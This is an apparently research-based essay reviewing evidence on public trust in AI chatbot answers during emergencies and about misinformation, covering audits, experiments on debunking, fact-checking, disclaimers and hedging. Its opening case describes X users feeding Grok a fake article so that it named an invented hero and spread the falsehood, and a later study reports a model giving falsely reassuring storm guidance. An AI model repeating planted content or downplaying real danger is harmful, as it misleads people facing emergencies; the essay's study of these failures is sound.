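On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. Ahmed al Ahmed, a 43-year-old tobacconist, wrestled a gun from one of them. That day, somebody registered a website called The Daily, which published a dramatic account of the attack in which the hero was Edward Crabtree, a man who does not exist. The site's only other working article seemed to be an invented story about a climate summit.

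Information Age, an Australian technology publication, traced how the name reached Grok. Two X users had taken offence at a popular post that treated Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam. One asked Grok for the hero's real name, and it correctly answered Ahmed. The other then gave it the text of the fake article, and Grok changed its answer, saying that Crabtree had disarmed the gunman, had been shot twice and was in line for a bravery award. Elsewhere it called Crabtree a 43-year-old IT professional, giving the invented man Ahmed's age.

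Other accounts tried the same trick, with mixed success. Grok also named Crabtree to a confused user who had not tried to trick it, and to someone asking about making a children's book. The falsehood came from outsiders and could spread without any action by the company that runs Grok or the people who received these later answers. A user who looked up the name could have found the same fake article and taken it as confirmation, much as participants in Yazan and colleagues' quiz could find web pages that agreed with the chatbot's mistakes.

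Grok made other errors about the attack, according to The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025). It described the verified video of Ahmed's struggle with the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, identified Ahmed in a photo as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, and said footage of another scene showed a cyclone. It withdrew the cyclone claim only after a user pressed it to look again.

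Users repeatedly corrected Grok about Crabtree, and its answers gradually improved, although it still sometimes gave the false name. When Information Age asked who had tackled the gunman, Grok named Ahmed and explained that the Crabtree story came from The Daily. In Sen and Lee's experiment, the chatbot corrected itself to the same person it had misled, but Grok's better answers did not reach people who had read the earlier ones and never asked again.

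The case shows that people were exposed to false answers, but not whether they believed them. Nobody measured how many readers accepted the Crabtree story, and the user who introduced it to Grok had already read it. Some users shared another false answer, that a photo of a bloodied survivor was "staged" or "fake". But people were already claiming that he was an actor, so those who shared Grok's answer may have wanted support for something they already believed.

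That verdict also cast doubt on something true. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that people who know convincing fakes exist may dismiss real evidence or hesitate over genuine warnings.

### How often chatbots are wrong about new events

Cases like Bondi Beach attract attention because the chatbot failed, so they can't show how common such failures are. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit aimed at a better estimate. Over two weeks in February 2026, researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day reports by six regional BBC services and put them to each of six commercial chatbots, collecting 12,600 answers.

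Among the best chatbots, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly and Grok 4 answered 95.0%. The six chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers, about 12% of the total. Accuracy averaged 79.3% for questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% for each of the other services. Over 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot found no relevant report or answered from a different one. When a chatbot found the right report, it almost always answered correctly.

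The four chatbots in this test scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. They did much worse when the researchers slipped a false detail into the question, such as a wrong attribution.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Answered correctly despite it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | not reported | 19% |

A chatbot could detect the false detail and still answer incorrectly. Grok 4 detected fewer false details than the other chatbots but answered correctly most often, because its searches often found the right facts anyway.

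This helps explain how a chatbot that is right 95% of the time could fail so badly after Bondi Beach. The audit's ordinary questions were clearly worded, and each had an answer in a published BBC report. People in an emergency often ask before any reliable report exists, and they may build a rumour into the question ("Why did they cancel the warning?"). Even without those problems, accuracy fell by 16 to 17% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Newer models have replaced the ones in the audit and may handle false premises better, but they still can't retrieve a report before someone writes it.

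Fact-checkers have continued to find chatbot errors in 2026. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in the first five months of its trial. Some involved images from wars. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (DFRLab, 2025) describes similar trouble in the first days of the June 2025 war, when Grok was inconsistent in judging whether footage was AI-generated. Some of the chatbots Full Fact tested gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. They improved because people had checked the claims and published the results, a process too slow for someone deciding whether to leave home.

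A chatbot can also mislead people in an emergency without stating anything false about it. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) replayed 69 cases in which a US weather alert was active and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how to prepare. When the model could not see the alerts, 26 of its 69 answers (37.7%) described conditions as calm or said there was no immediate threat. When it could see them, none did. Instructing the model to admit that it couldn't see live alerts did not help. It admitted this in only 12 of 69 answers, and 31 were falsely reassuring.

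None of these answers explicitly denied that an alert existed, so a user would have had no specific claim to look up. Even when the model could see the alerts, under neutral instructions it also raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases where there was no alert. It stopped doing so only under the instructions written for the finished product. The same model can therefore deserve a lot of trust or very little, depending on a data feed and a few lines of instructions that users don't see.

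The exact percentages are less certain than the contrast. Fadurudeen built the system and labelled all the answers alone, and wrote the final labelling rules after a first pass through some of the answers. The collection of alerts had long gaps and probably missed many brief alerts, such as tornado warnings. It included no alerts of the most severe kind.

### When an AI and the authorities disagree

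Someone in Hawaii who read Grok's answer might also have received the official warning on their phone. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments on how people respond to both sources, with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from an AI, and trusted both more when they agreed. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the more serious warning, apparently because they expected to regret ignoring it. Madanay and colleagues' participants responded similarly when a radiologist and an AI disagreed. A chatbot's false reassurance therefore probably does the most harm when people have no other source of information.

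Following the more serious warning is often sensible. Suppose that staying put when a dangerous wave comes is 100 times as bad as evacuating for nothing. Evacuating is then worthwhile whenever the chance of such a wave is above 1%. Suppose also that an active warning means a 20% chance of one, and that a chatbot reports that the warning is over. If the report is right with probability *r*, and a cancelled warning means no danger, staying put makes sense only when

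(1 − *r*) × 20% < 1%

so *r* must be above 95%. The inputs are invented, but they show how demanding the standard is. Even the best chatbots in the Stanford audit only just reached 95%, on clear questions about events that journalists had already covered.

A University of Texas study seems to conflict with the Chinese one. Texas Connect (2025) reports that people often found emergency messages written by AI more credible than those written by humans. The two results could both be true, because the author of a message can differ from the authority behind it. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) explains that emergency managers tend to use jargon and leave out information. An AI may write a clearer alert than they do, while people still give more weight to an alert with the government's name on it.

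### Experiments with floods, hurricanes and fires

In most experiments on chatbots in emergencies, an official chatbot, or something like one, gives people accurate advice. These experiments can show what makes people trust such a chatbot or say they would follow its advice, but not whether that trust makes people accept false information.

One study suggests that even a chatbot that gives sound information could make people less cautious. Shupei Yuan showed about 433 people flood information based on the US government's ready.gov website, on a plain page, a page with a comment box or a page with a chatbot. *How Does Chatbot Use Affect Perceptions of Crisis Situations?* (Bruns, 2025) summarises the results from a conference talk. People with the chatbot thought the process of getting information was fairer, which was linked to seeing the flood as less risky. They also thought the outcomes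 were less fair, which was linked to being less willing to evacuate.

People may feel safer when they can ask questions and get patient answers, even though the flood is just as dangerous, but a second study counts against this explanation. Yuan had about 190 people use chatbots designed to differ in both kinds of fairness, and found no significant effects. If fairness had caused the changes in the first study, varying it directly should have had some effect, although 190 people may be too few to detect a small one. Yuan also suggested that the first chatbot was so limited that it may have kept repeating itself. The participants were imagining a flood, and they only said how willing they would be to evacuate.

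Trust and intentions were more clearly linked in a study about hurricanes. In *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked 441 Black, Hispanic and white residents of Florida to imagine that forecasters expected a hurricane in the coming weeks. Participants then talked to a GPT-4 chatbot playing a member of a government emergency team. Those who found it more credible were more willing to share its information (*r* = .38), felt better prepared (*r* = .27) and were more likely to say they would look for information from government agencies (*r* = .26).

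The last correlation is the opposite of what Yazan and colleagues found in their quiz, where more trusting people checked less. This may be because Zhao's chatbot represented the government, so people who trusted it were also more likely to turn to the government for more information. Zhao's participants also reported only what they planned to do.

Changing the chatbot's manner had little overall effect. A formal tone made the chatbot seem less friendly, but more credible when perceived friendliness was held constant. The first effect lowered willingness to share by 0.18 points and the second raised it by 0.17, so they nearly cancelled out. Some chatbots also adapted their language and advice to the participant's ethnic group. People who thought the advice suited their community found the chatbot more credible, but being assigned a tailored chatbot was not significantly correlated with credibility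 (*r* = −.09). An agency that adopted either style might therefore see no change in what people intend to do.

A fire leaves much less time to decide than a hurricane forecast does. In Kellij and Kerstholt's *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, 606 members of the Dutch public watched a two-minute video in which a first responder asked a chatbot about an emergency in a building. They imagined themselves as the responder and rated how likely they would be to send a team in, wait for help or do nothing. The chatbot sounded either human-like or mechanical. One group was told nothing about its reliability, a second was told that it was about 75% correct, and a third was told this and also saw its less certain statements highlighted in a lighter blue.

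Neither the human-like language nor the information about reliability significantly changed people's trust or their choice of action. Average trust was between 4.71 and 4.97 out of 7 in all six groups. This doesn't show that people ignore uncertainty in an emergency, because the stated reliability of 75% was close to what viewers already assumed about the chatbot. Those who received no information about reliability guessed that it was about 69% reliable, and those given the figure put it at 70% to 73%. Only about half of those given only the figure later remembered receiving any information about reliability. Describing the chatbot as 30% correct would have been a stronger test.

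People did seem to remember less when they were given the reliability information, but only with the human-like chatbot, not the mechanical one. Those told nothing about the human-like chatbot's reliability scored 5.61 out of 7 on questions about the video and the instructions, compared with 5.04 for those given the figure and 4.82 for those who also saw the highlighting. If the result holds up, a warning about uncertainty could make people take in less of what a chatbot tells them, including details they need in an emergency, such as where the fire is. But the researchers had not set out to test memory, and they call this finding preliminary.

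### Official chatbots in the pandemic and after

Many public bodies launched chatbots during the COVID-19 pandemic. They mostly answered common questions about the virus, and some helped people judge their symptoms. (Other researchers tested whether chatbots could correct myths about COVID-19, which is a different use.)

In spring 2020, as COVID-19 cases were rising quickly, Olk, Tscheulin and Zogaj, in *Crisis communication via COVID-19 Chatbots*, showed 247 people a video of a citizen talking to a city's chatbot. Participants' intention to comply with its instructions had almost no correlation with how competent (*r* = .06) or warm (*r* = .02) they thought it was. Trusting belief was thus almost unrelated to trust intention. Stressing the harm that would follow if people ignored the rules raised intention to comply by almost a point on a seven-point scale, but only when the chatbot also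 used emojis. Perhaps people had already decided whether to follow the rules, or they were responding to the threat regardless of who described it. A chatbot giving false instructions might then gain compliance by frightening people, without winning their trust.

Hofeditz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Crisis Communication in Public Institutions*, studied what makes a public institution's crisis chatbot seem trustworthy. They built one COVID-19 chatbot with privacy notices, links to sources and an official-looking website, and one without these features. In preliminary data from 101 people, those who thought their chatbot was more secure, transparent, accountable and fair also found it more trustworthy. The researchers did not report whether people trusted the first chatbot more than the second, so the features themselves may have had no effect. If they do increase trust,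 they would also do so for a fraudster, who could imitate an official website as the researchers did with that of Germany's public health institute.

Studies of real users in a real emergency are much rarer. Chagas, Pagano and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating User Experience With a Chatbot Designed as a Public Health Response*, surveyed people who had used a Brazilian chatbot called Ana to check their symptoms. Respondents rated its usefulness at 4.57 out of 5, but only 63 of 622 users answered the survey, and the 622 did not include people who had given up on Ana in frustration. The survey covered satisfaction and ease of use, not trust or whether people followed the advice.

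In the largest study, run in April 2025, Geiger and colleagues showed 3,000 people in Germany a radiation emergency scenario, either an accident at a nuclear power plant near the border or a lost radioactive capsule, and then a video of a chatbot from the country's radiation protection office. They recommend giving the chatbot a woman's first name, informal language and suitable emojis, along with factual answers and clear sources. Emergency agencies may disagree. Stieglitz, Hofeditz and colleagues interviewed practitioners in Germany and Australia for *Design principles for conversational agents to support Emergency Management Agencies* (2022) and concluded that official chatbots should have as few human-like features as possible.

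The radiation office plans to avoid part of the danger by using a rule-based chatbot, which matches keywords in a question to answers that staff have written in advance. Such a chatbot can't invent a shelter, though it can pick the wrong answer or give an outdated one. Designing it to gain more trust is fairly safe. Giving the same name and emojis to a chatbot that composes its own answers would make people more likely to accept its errors too, if they respond as they did to the warm chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' quiz.

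### False advice in an emergency

None of the experiments above gave people false emergency advice to see whether they would follow it. *To Run or Not to Run*, an abstract for a 2025 conference, describes a design that would. In it, 420 people from a disaster-prone community see a social media post about an approaching hurricane, labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Half of the posts give the wrong address and route for a shelter. The researchers expect an error to damage trust in the AI more than trust in the human, but the abstract contains no results.

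Even with results, the experiment would not show how people react to errors they don't notice, which are the most dangerous kind, because the researchers chose an address that local people would easily recognise as wrong. A visitor who doesn't know the area would not recognise the mistake. The experiment also uses a single post, so people can't question the AI as they would a chatbot, and it measures only how likely people say they are to follow the advice.

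Evidence of how people actually behave comes mainly from news reports. In September 2026, rangers had to rescue three hikers who had used Google's Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in California (Tangermann, 2026, *Hikers Rescued After Using Google AI to Plan Disastrous Trip*). A single rescue is weak evidence about trust, since hikers who use guidebooks also get into trouble, and these three might have set out badly prepared without Gemini.

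The following month, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast, an emergency manager in Alabama had a chatbot make a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. The manager published it to draw attention to the risk in one county. Laura Myers of the University of Alabama told Bittle that the graphic was inaccurate. Residents who saw it would have received it from the county rather than directly from a chatbot, and if they resemble the participants in the Chinese experiments, they would have trusted it more as a result.

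## Does trust help a chatbot correct false beliefs, and do people share what it says?

If trust makes people more willing to accept a chatbot's false answers, it should also make them more willing to accept its corrections of myths they picked up elsewhere. The best-known test of such corrections is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which randomly assigned 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss either that theory or an unrelated topic with GPT-4 Turbo.

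Participants first described a theory they believed, gave their reasons and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The chatbot received these answers and instructions to argue against the theory. After three exchanges, lasting about eight minutes, belief had fallen by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers followed up with the first group two months later, belief had not risen again.

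The chatbot didn't seem to make people more doubtful in general. When participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, their belief in it did not fall. These were only 1.2% of cases, so this is a rough check. A professional fact-checker checked 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

People who had more trust in generative AI or in institutions changed their minds more. But the chatbot also worked on people who barely trusted AI. Their median estimated effect was 9.8 points, roughly 30% below the average of about 14 points across the two experiments. Later experiments by Costello's team found that more trusting people are also easier to persuade of a conspiracy theory.

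### Does it matter who seems to be talking?

One way to test the role of trust is to keep the arguments the same and change who appears to make them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert, but GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, by about 5. Neither the label nor a more human-like tone made a significant difference.

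Boissin and colleagues conclude that the evidence persuades people, rather than any perception that the AI is trustworthy or impartial. The claim about evidence is well supported, but ruling out the effect of that perception goes too far. Participants may have trusted the AI and the expert about equally, in which case swapping the labels would not have changed their trust in the source.

A newer experiment did find that belief fell less when people knew they were talking to an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines discuss a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4. Belief fell by 7.1 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by 12.9 points among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep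 up the pretence, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes.

These figures may overstate the human label's advantage, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, leaving about 180 in that group. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would have reduced the group's average fall to about 8.8 points, and most of the gap would disappear. That is an extreme assumption, but people who suspect a deception may well be harder to persuade.

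Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. In the AI group, people who trusted AI over humans to discuss their beliefs changed their minds more (correlation of .33). But participants gave both ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have raised them.

Suspicion about a chatbot's motives may matter more than general trust in AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found in an experiment that making a chatbot seem politically biased weakened its ability to correct misconceptions. People rated it less persuasive by 0.31 standard deviations, but their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10. But David Rand told Nieman Lab for *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) that debunking worked just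 as well when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. The two results are compatible if people mind bias more than attempts to persuade them, since someone can openly argue for a position and still be honest about the evidence.

Trust could also matter a great deal by affecting whether people use a chatbot at all, which these experiments did not test. Participants were paid to take part, but a conspiracy believer at home can ignore a debunking chatbot. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that presented mainstream and alternative views side by side. People who trusted it and considered it useful were more likely to say they would use it. People with stronger conspiracy beliefs liked it even more than others did, but this may be because it included their own view.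 The researchers measured whether people accepted the chatbot, not whether it corrected their beliefs.

### Scripted chatbots and vaccine myths

Older chatbots, which could not tailor their arguments to the user, are a useful comparison. Wang and Tanes-Ehle (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Conversational Chatbots on Changing Conspiracy Beliefs about Science*, gave 189 people either an article or a scripted chatbot with equivalent information. Some participants believed that COVID-19 was engineered and released on purpose, or were unsure. Others believed, or were unsure, that climate scientists manipulate their data. One version of the chatbot sympathised with people's confusion, and the other mostly stuck to the facts.

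| Fall in agreement with the conspiracy theory (seven-point scale) | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| More empathetic chatbot | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Less empathetic chatbot | 0.03 | 0.29 |

On COVID-19, the article worked better than the less empathetic chatbot, though people found both chatbots more pleasant. On climate change, the three did not differ significantly overall, but the empathetic chatbot beat the article among people who were comfortable with ambiguity. People rated the article and the chatbots about equally credible on both topics, so a difference in trust probably doesn't explain the COVID-19 result.

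Wang and Tanes-Ehle suggest that the chatbot prompted people to put their own views into words and then couldn't respond to those views. GPT-4 Turbo could, which may be why it did much better. But the COVID-19 result could also be due to chance, since each group had only about 30 people. The groups are also harder to compare because an attention check removed 31 people from the chatbot groups but did not apply to the article group.

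In a master's thesis, *Using Chatbots to Correct COVID-19 Misinformation*, Gong (2022) tested chatbot styles on 791 unvaccinated Americans. Participants read a claim that mRNA vaccines might alter human DNA, then asked a chatbot about it. All the chatbots gave the same core correction. Some also greeted the user, repeated the question and offered more detail; some expressed sympathy; and some did both.

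The more interactive people found their chatbot, the more their belief in the myth fell and their intention to get vaccinated rose. People who found it more empathetic became more willing to get vaccinated, but their belief in the myth fell no further than other people's. A chatbot that seems empathetic may therefore move people towards a decision without changing what they think is true. Gong did not measure trust, and both perceptions are only correlated with the changes.

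The effect of interactivity was also small. People rated the interactive chatbot 0.53 points higher on interactivity, and each point was associated with a further 0.17-point fall in belief, which gives an extra fall of about 0.09 points. Of the people who used the interactive chatbot, 36% declined its offer of more detail and so missed part of the correction. They changed their minds less, but they may have been harder to persuade anyway.

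The main experiment compared chatbots only with one another, so it can't show how well any of them worked compared with no correction. The evidence for that comes from a pre-test in which 42 students read the false claim that they should wash fruit in diluted bleach. Belief fell by 0.67 points among those who received a correction and rose by 0.10 among the rest. Gong's main sample also left out 337 people who strayed from the instructions, including some who typed comments such as "This sounds like propaganda", although public health chatbots would have to deal with such people.

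On social media, people often see a correction addressed to someone else. Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, showed parents mock Reddit threads in which someone claimed the vaccine causes autoimmune disease. Parents who saw a correction from an account called "AI_checker" held more accurate beliefs than parents who saw no thread. The same correction from an ordinary user had no significant effect. Once another user responded with a second false claim, neither the bot's corrections nor a person's helped. The bot's advantage may not reflect trust in AI, because only about half of the parents could say who had posted the first correction.

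### A better answer today, but no lasting skill

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether learning from a chatbot why one story is false helps people spot other false stories. The study followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

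The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items it discussed, but they did not get better across sessions at judging items before talking to it. Their accuracy at the start of the last session was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last.

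Almost all of that fall came from participants becoming more likely to believe fake items. The researchers' estimates imply that accuracy fell by about 26 points on fake items and 3 on real ones, so the discernment score *T* − *F* fell by about 0.29.

Rani and colleagues see this as a sign of dependence on the AI, but the experiment had no group that did the same sessions without a chatbot. Participants may have grown bored with the task by the third session, and the new items always came last, when they were most tired. The lack of improvement at the start of each session is the more reliable finding.

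Participants also had little reason to think for themselves. The researchers had removed the items the chatbot misjudged in testing, so relying on it was a good strategy for the rest. When participants started out wrong, they changed their answer in 81% of conversations.

### When an AI fact-check is wrong or unsure

AI fact-checkers make mistakes, which can lead people who trust them to doubt true claims. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with ChatGPT's verdict on each, and asked some whether they believed the headlines and others whether they would share them. ChatGPT correctly identified most of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones, either in what they believed or in what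 they were willing to share. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure.

Another group could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict. DeVerna and colleagues compared how often people believed headlines when they looked at the verdict and when they didn't.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Difference in belief when people looked (percentage points) |
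|---|---|---|
| True | True | +7.5 |
| True | False | −16.6 |
| True | Unsure | +5.5 (not significant) |
| False | False | +29.4 |
| False | Unsure | +28.1 |

In the fourth row, people who saw a correct verdict of "false" were much more likely to believe the headline, probably because they chose to look up headlines they were already inclined to believe. The same habit could explain the fifth row, so these figures are poor evidence that hedging misleads people. The experiment in which people could not choose is better evidence. The habit is less likely to explain the second row, because belief fell despite it. Wrongly calling a true headline false may therefore do more damage than the 16.6-point figure reflects.

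DeVerna told PsyPost that the study used an outdated version of ChatGPT and showed people a single response instead of letting them have a conversation. A current model would make fewer mistakes and could explain any uncertainty in its answer if a user asked.

An experiment in Singapore suggests that people may not follow the fact-checker they say they trust most. Lim (2024), in *Fact Checking Chatbot*, showed 527 residents 16 headlines in a mock WhatsApp chat, each with a verdict of true or false. The verdict came from the government, a newspaper, an AI system or an unnamed checker, and half of the verdicts were wrong.

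| Fact-checker | Trust (1–7) | Judgements that matched the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 5.45 | 58% |
| News outlets | 5.01 | 61% |
| AI | 4.51 | 68% |
| None named | not asked | 61% |

People were more accurate with the AI than with any other checker when the verdict was right, and less accurate with it than with the government or the newspaper when the verdict was wrong. This is what one would expect if they relied on the AI more.

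According to the paper's abstract, people who trusted the government more tended to follow its verdicts less. The table doesn't establish this, because its results are averages for the whole sample. The government could have the highest average trust and the lowest average compliance even if the individuals who trusted it most also followed its verdicts most.

The choice of headlines may explain why people followed the government least. Many of them were about the government itself, including a claim that it had wasted billions on public projects. A person can trust the government in general and still doubt its verdict on its own conduct. Lim doesn't report rotating the headlines among the fact-checkers, so the AI may have been given headlines where its verdicts were easier to accept. The headlines also date from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT, when few people had experience of an AI answering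 their questions.

### Saying you would share and sharing

Lim measured only what people believed, not whether they would share the corrections. Ho, Wijaya and Ou (2025), in *Designing chatbots for misinformation correction*, varied how human a chatbot seemed and how expert it was. Human-like cues increased both trust in the chatbot and people's intention to share its corrections. Trust may have made people more willing to share, or the cues may have raised both separately. The experiment covered only corrections, but if the cues have the same effect when the chatbot is wrong, they would help spread its errors too.

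People's willingness to share a claim is weak evidence that they believe it. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a review of the research, describes an experiment in which some people judged the accuracy of 30 headlines about COVID-19 and others said whether they would share them. The first group distinguished true headlines from false ones better than the second. People may share something because it is funny, alarming or useful in an argument, without considering whether it is true. They may also believe a chatbot's answer and not share it, as most people probably do with advice about a rash.

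People's stated intentions are also a weak guide to what they share. Survey respondents can say they would share an item with one click that nobody sees, but on social media people must first notice the item among everything else and then risk looking foolish in front of friends or colleagues. Surveys also give every respondent equal weight, whereas one person with a large following can spread a falsehood further than thousands of others combined.

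Knowing that an AI wrote something seems to reduce willingness to share it only slightly, if at all. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that labeling AI-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.12 points on a six-point scale. Willingness to share them fell by 0.10 points, but that could have been chance (*p* = .085). People who pass on a chatbot's answer may also leave out where it came from.

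### Chatbot answers in public

The best evidence of what people do comes from X, where users can ask Grok a question by mentioning it in a reply, and its answer appears publicly in the thread. *Asking Grok* (2026) covers 69,157 posts on which users did this, mostly to get information or check a claim.

Grok answers far more of these requests than Community Notes, X's own correction system, does. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, but X displays only some of them. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok gave 30,390 answers, while only 968 of the posts had a displayed note, and only 55 of those had one before the first question to Grok. People who asked early therefore rarely had a note to compare with Grok's answer.

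Grok also rates some posts as true, and those posts had received about half of all the likes on the posts in the study. If it wrongly rates a false post as true, everyone who reads the thread sees that rating, including people who would never have asked Grok.

Some X users bring Grok into a thread to correct someone else. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compares 50 such corrections with 50 that people wrote themselves, on topics including vaccines, climate change and mass shootings. As the title suggests, users may do this partly to avoid being attacked themselves, which wouldn't require them to trust Grok much. They could also use it because they expect the person they're correcting to trust it. The researchers chose equal numbers of Grok and human corrections, so the comparison can't show how common the practice is.

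These studies count requests and answers, so they don't show how many people reposted an answer, or whether those who did trusted Grok more than those who didn't. They also miss chatbot answers that people copy into private messages or repeat in conversation, where nothing shows that the answer came from a chatbot.

Even less is known about how people share a chatbot's own falsehoods. After the Bondi Beach shooting, some users shared Grok's false claim that a photo of a survivor was staged, but nobody counted them or asked whether they believed it. Ho and colleagues asked about sharing corrections, and DeVerna and colleagues about sharing headlines that an AI had checked. Neither study asked whether people would share an answer the chatbot had got wrong.

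## What helps people resist a chatbot's false answer?

A measure is useful only if it raises discernment (*T* − *F*, the share of true answers people accept minus the share of false answers they accept). Several of the studies below tested only true answers or only false ones, so they cannot show whether a measure raises discernment.

### Disclaimers

The simplest measure is a standing notice, such as OpenAI's line "ChatGPT can make mistakes." In October 2023, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *AI talking science*, showed 508 German adults an explanation of nanoparticles in sunscreen from a chatbot called ChatAI. Some participants first read that nobody knew where the chatbot's data came from and that the quality might be poor.

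The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot (*p* = .114) or how credible they found its explanation (*p* = .152). It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. People's existing attitudes to chatbots made far more difference. Many participants may have missed the disclaimer, since 55% failed an attention check, but the results were much the same when those participants were excluded.

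ChatAI's explanation was correct, so the experiment tested only *T*. People kept believing the explanation despite the disclaimer, which was not a failure. They might have reacted differently to the same disclaimer if it had appeared above a false explanation.

Still, there is reason to expect little from a notice like this, because it appears with every answer, right or wrong, so people can't use it to decide which ones to doubt. It can help only by making them think harder or check the answers.

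In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and photographs of two jars. They had to estimate the number of items in each jar, one of which held 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Participants answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw the advice unchanged, while others saw it with a disclaimer, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that didn't state the answer.

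Adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words and withholding the answer all reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people ignore good advice too. Only the disclaimer made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad, and only on the two logic questions, which is weak evidence for recommending disclaimers. Highlighting had the smallest effect, perhaps because uncertainty about a word doesn't always mean uncertainty about the claim. Withholding the answer made people better at judging when to rely on themselves, but they took significantly longer.

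### Hedged wording

Unlike a disclaimer, a hedge applies to one answer, and its exact wording strongly affects whether people rely on that answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". They relied on answers that began "I would answer it's", which makes no claim about certainty, 68% of the time, more often than those that began "I'm pretty sure it's".

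Those figures don't separate true answers from false ones, but an experiment on medical questions did. In September 2023, researchers had 404 Americans answer eight difficult yes-or-no questions. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. Some answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" for one of these groups, and with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems like" for another. Everyone could open the linked sources or search the web.

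| Type of hedge | Answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *T* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure" | Not hedged | 92.2% | 56.4% | 0.36 |
| "I'm not sure" | Hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% | 0.41 |
| "It's not clear" | Not hedged | 94.8% | 67.2% | 0.28 |
| "It's not clear" | Hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.31 |

Both hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. The impersonal hedge reduced the two by similar amounts (15 and 12 points), so it worked largely by making people more cautious about all answers. This breakdown was exploratory, and people became only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is firmer for overall accuracy, which was 72.8% among people whose chatbot said "I'm not sure" and 63.9% among those whose chatbot never hedged. People without AI did at least as well (74.2%), which is unsurprising because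 nearly all of them searched the web and the chatbot was wrong half the time.

The hedges were a poor guide to which answers were wrong, but they may have helped by prompting participants to search for themselves. In the "I'm not sure" group, participants reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. These self-reports may be inaccurate, because participants also said they had read the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers, while the logs recorded a click for only about a third.

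If hedges did track errors, they could do much more. Suppose people accept a share *a* of plain answers and a smaller share *b* of hedged ones, and have no other way of telling right from wrong. If the chatbot hedges a share *w* of its wrong answers and *r* of its right ones, then

*T* − *F* = (*a* − *b*) × (*w* − *r*)

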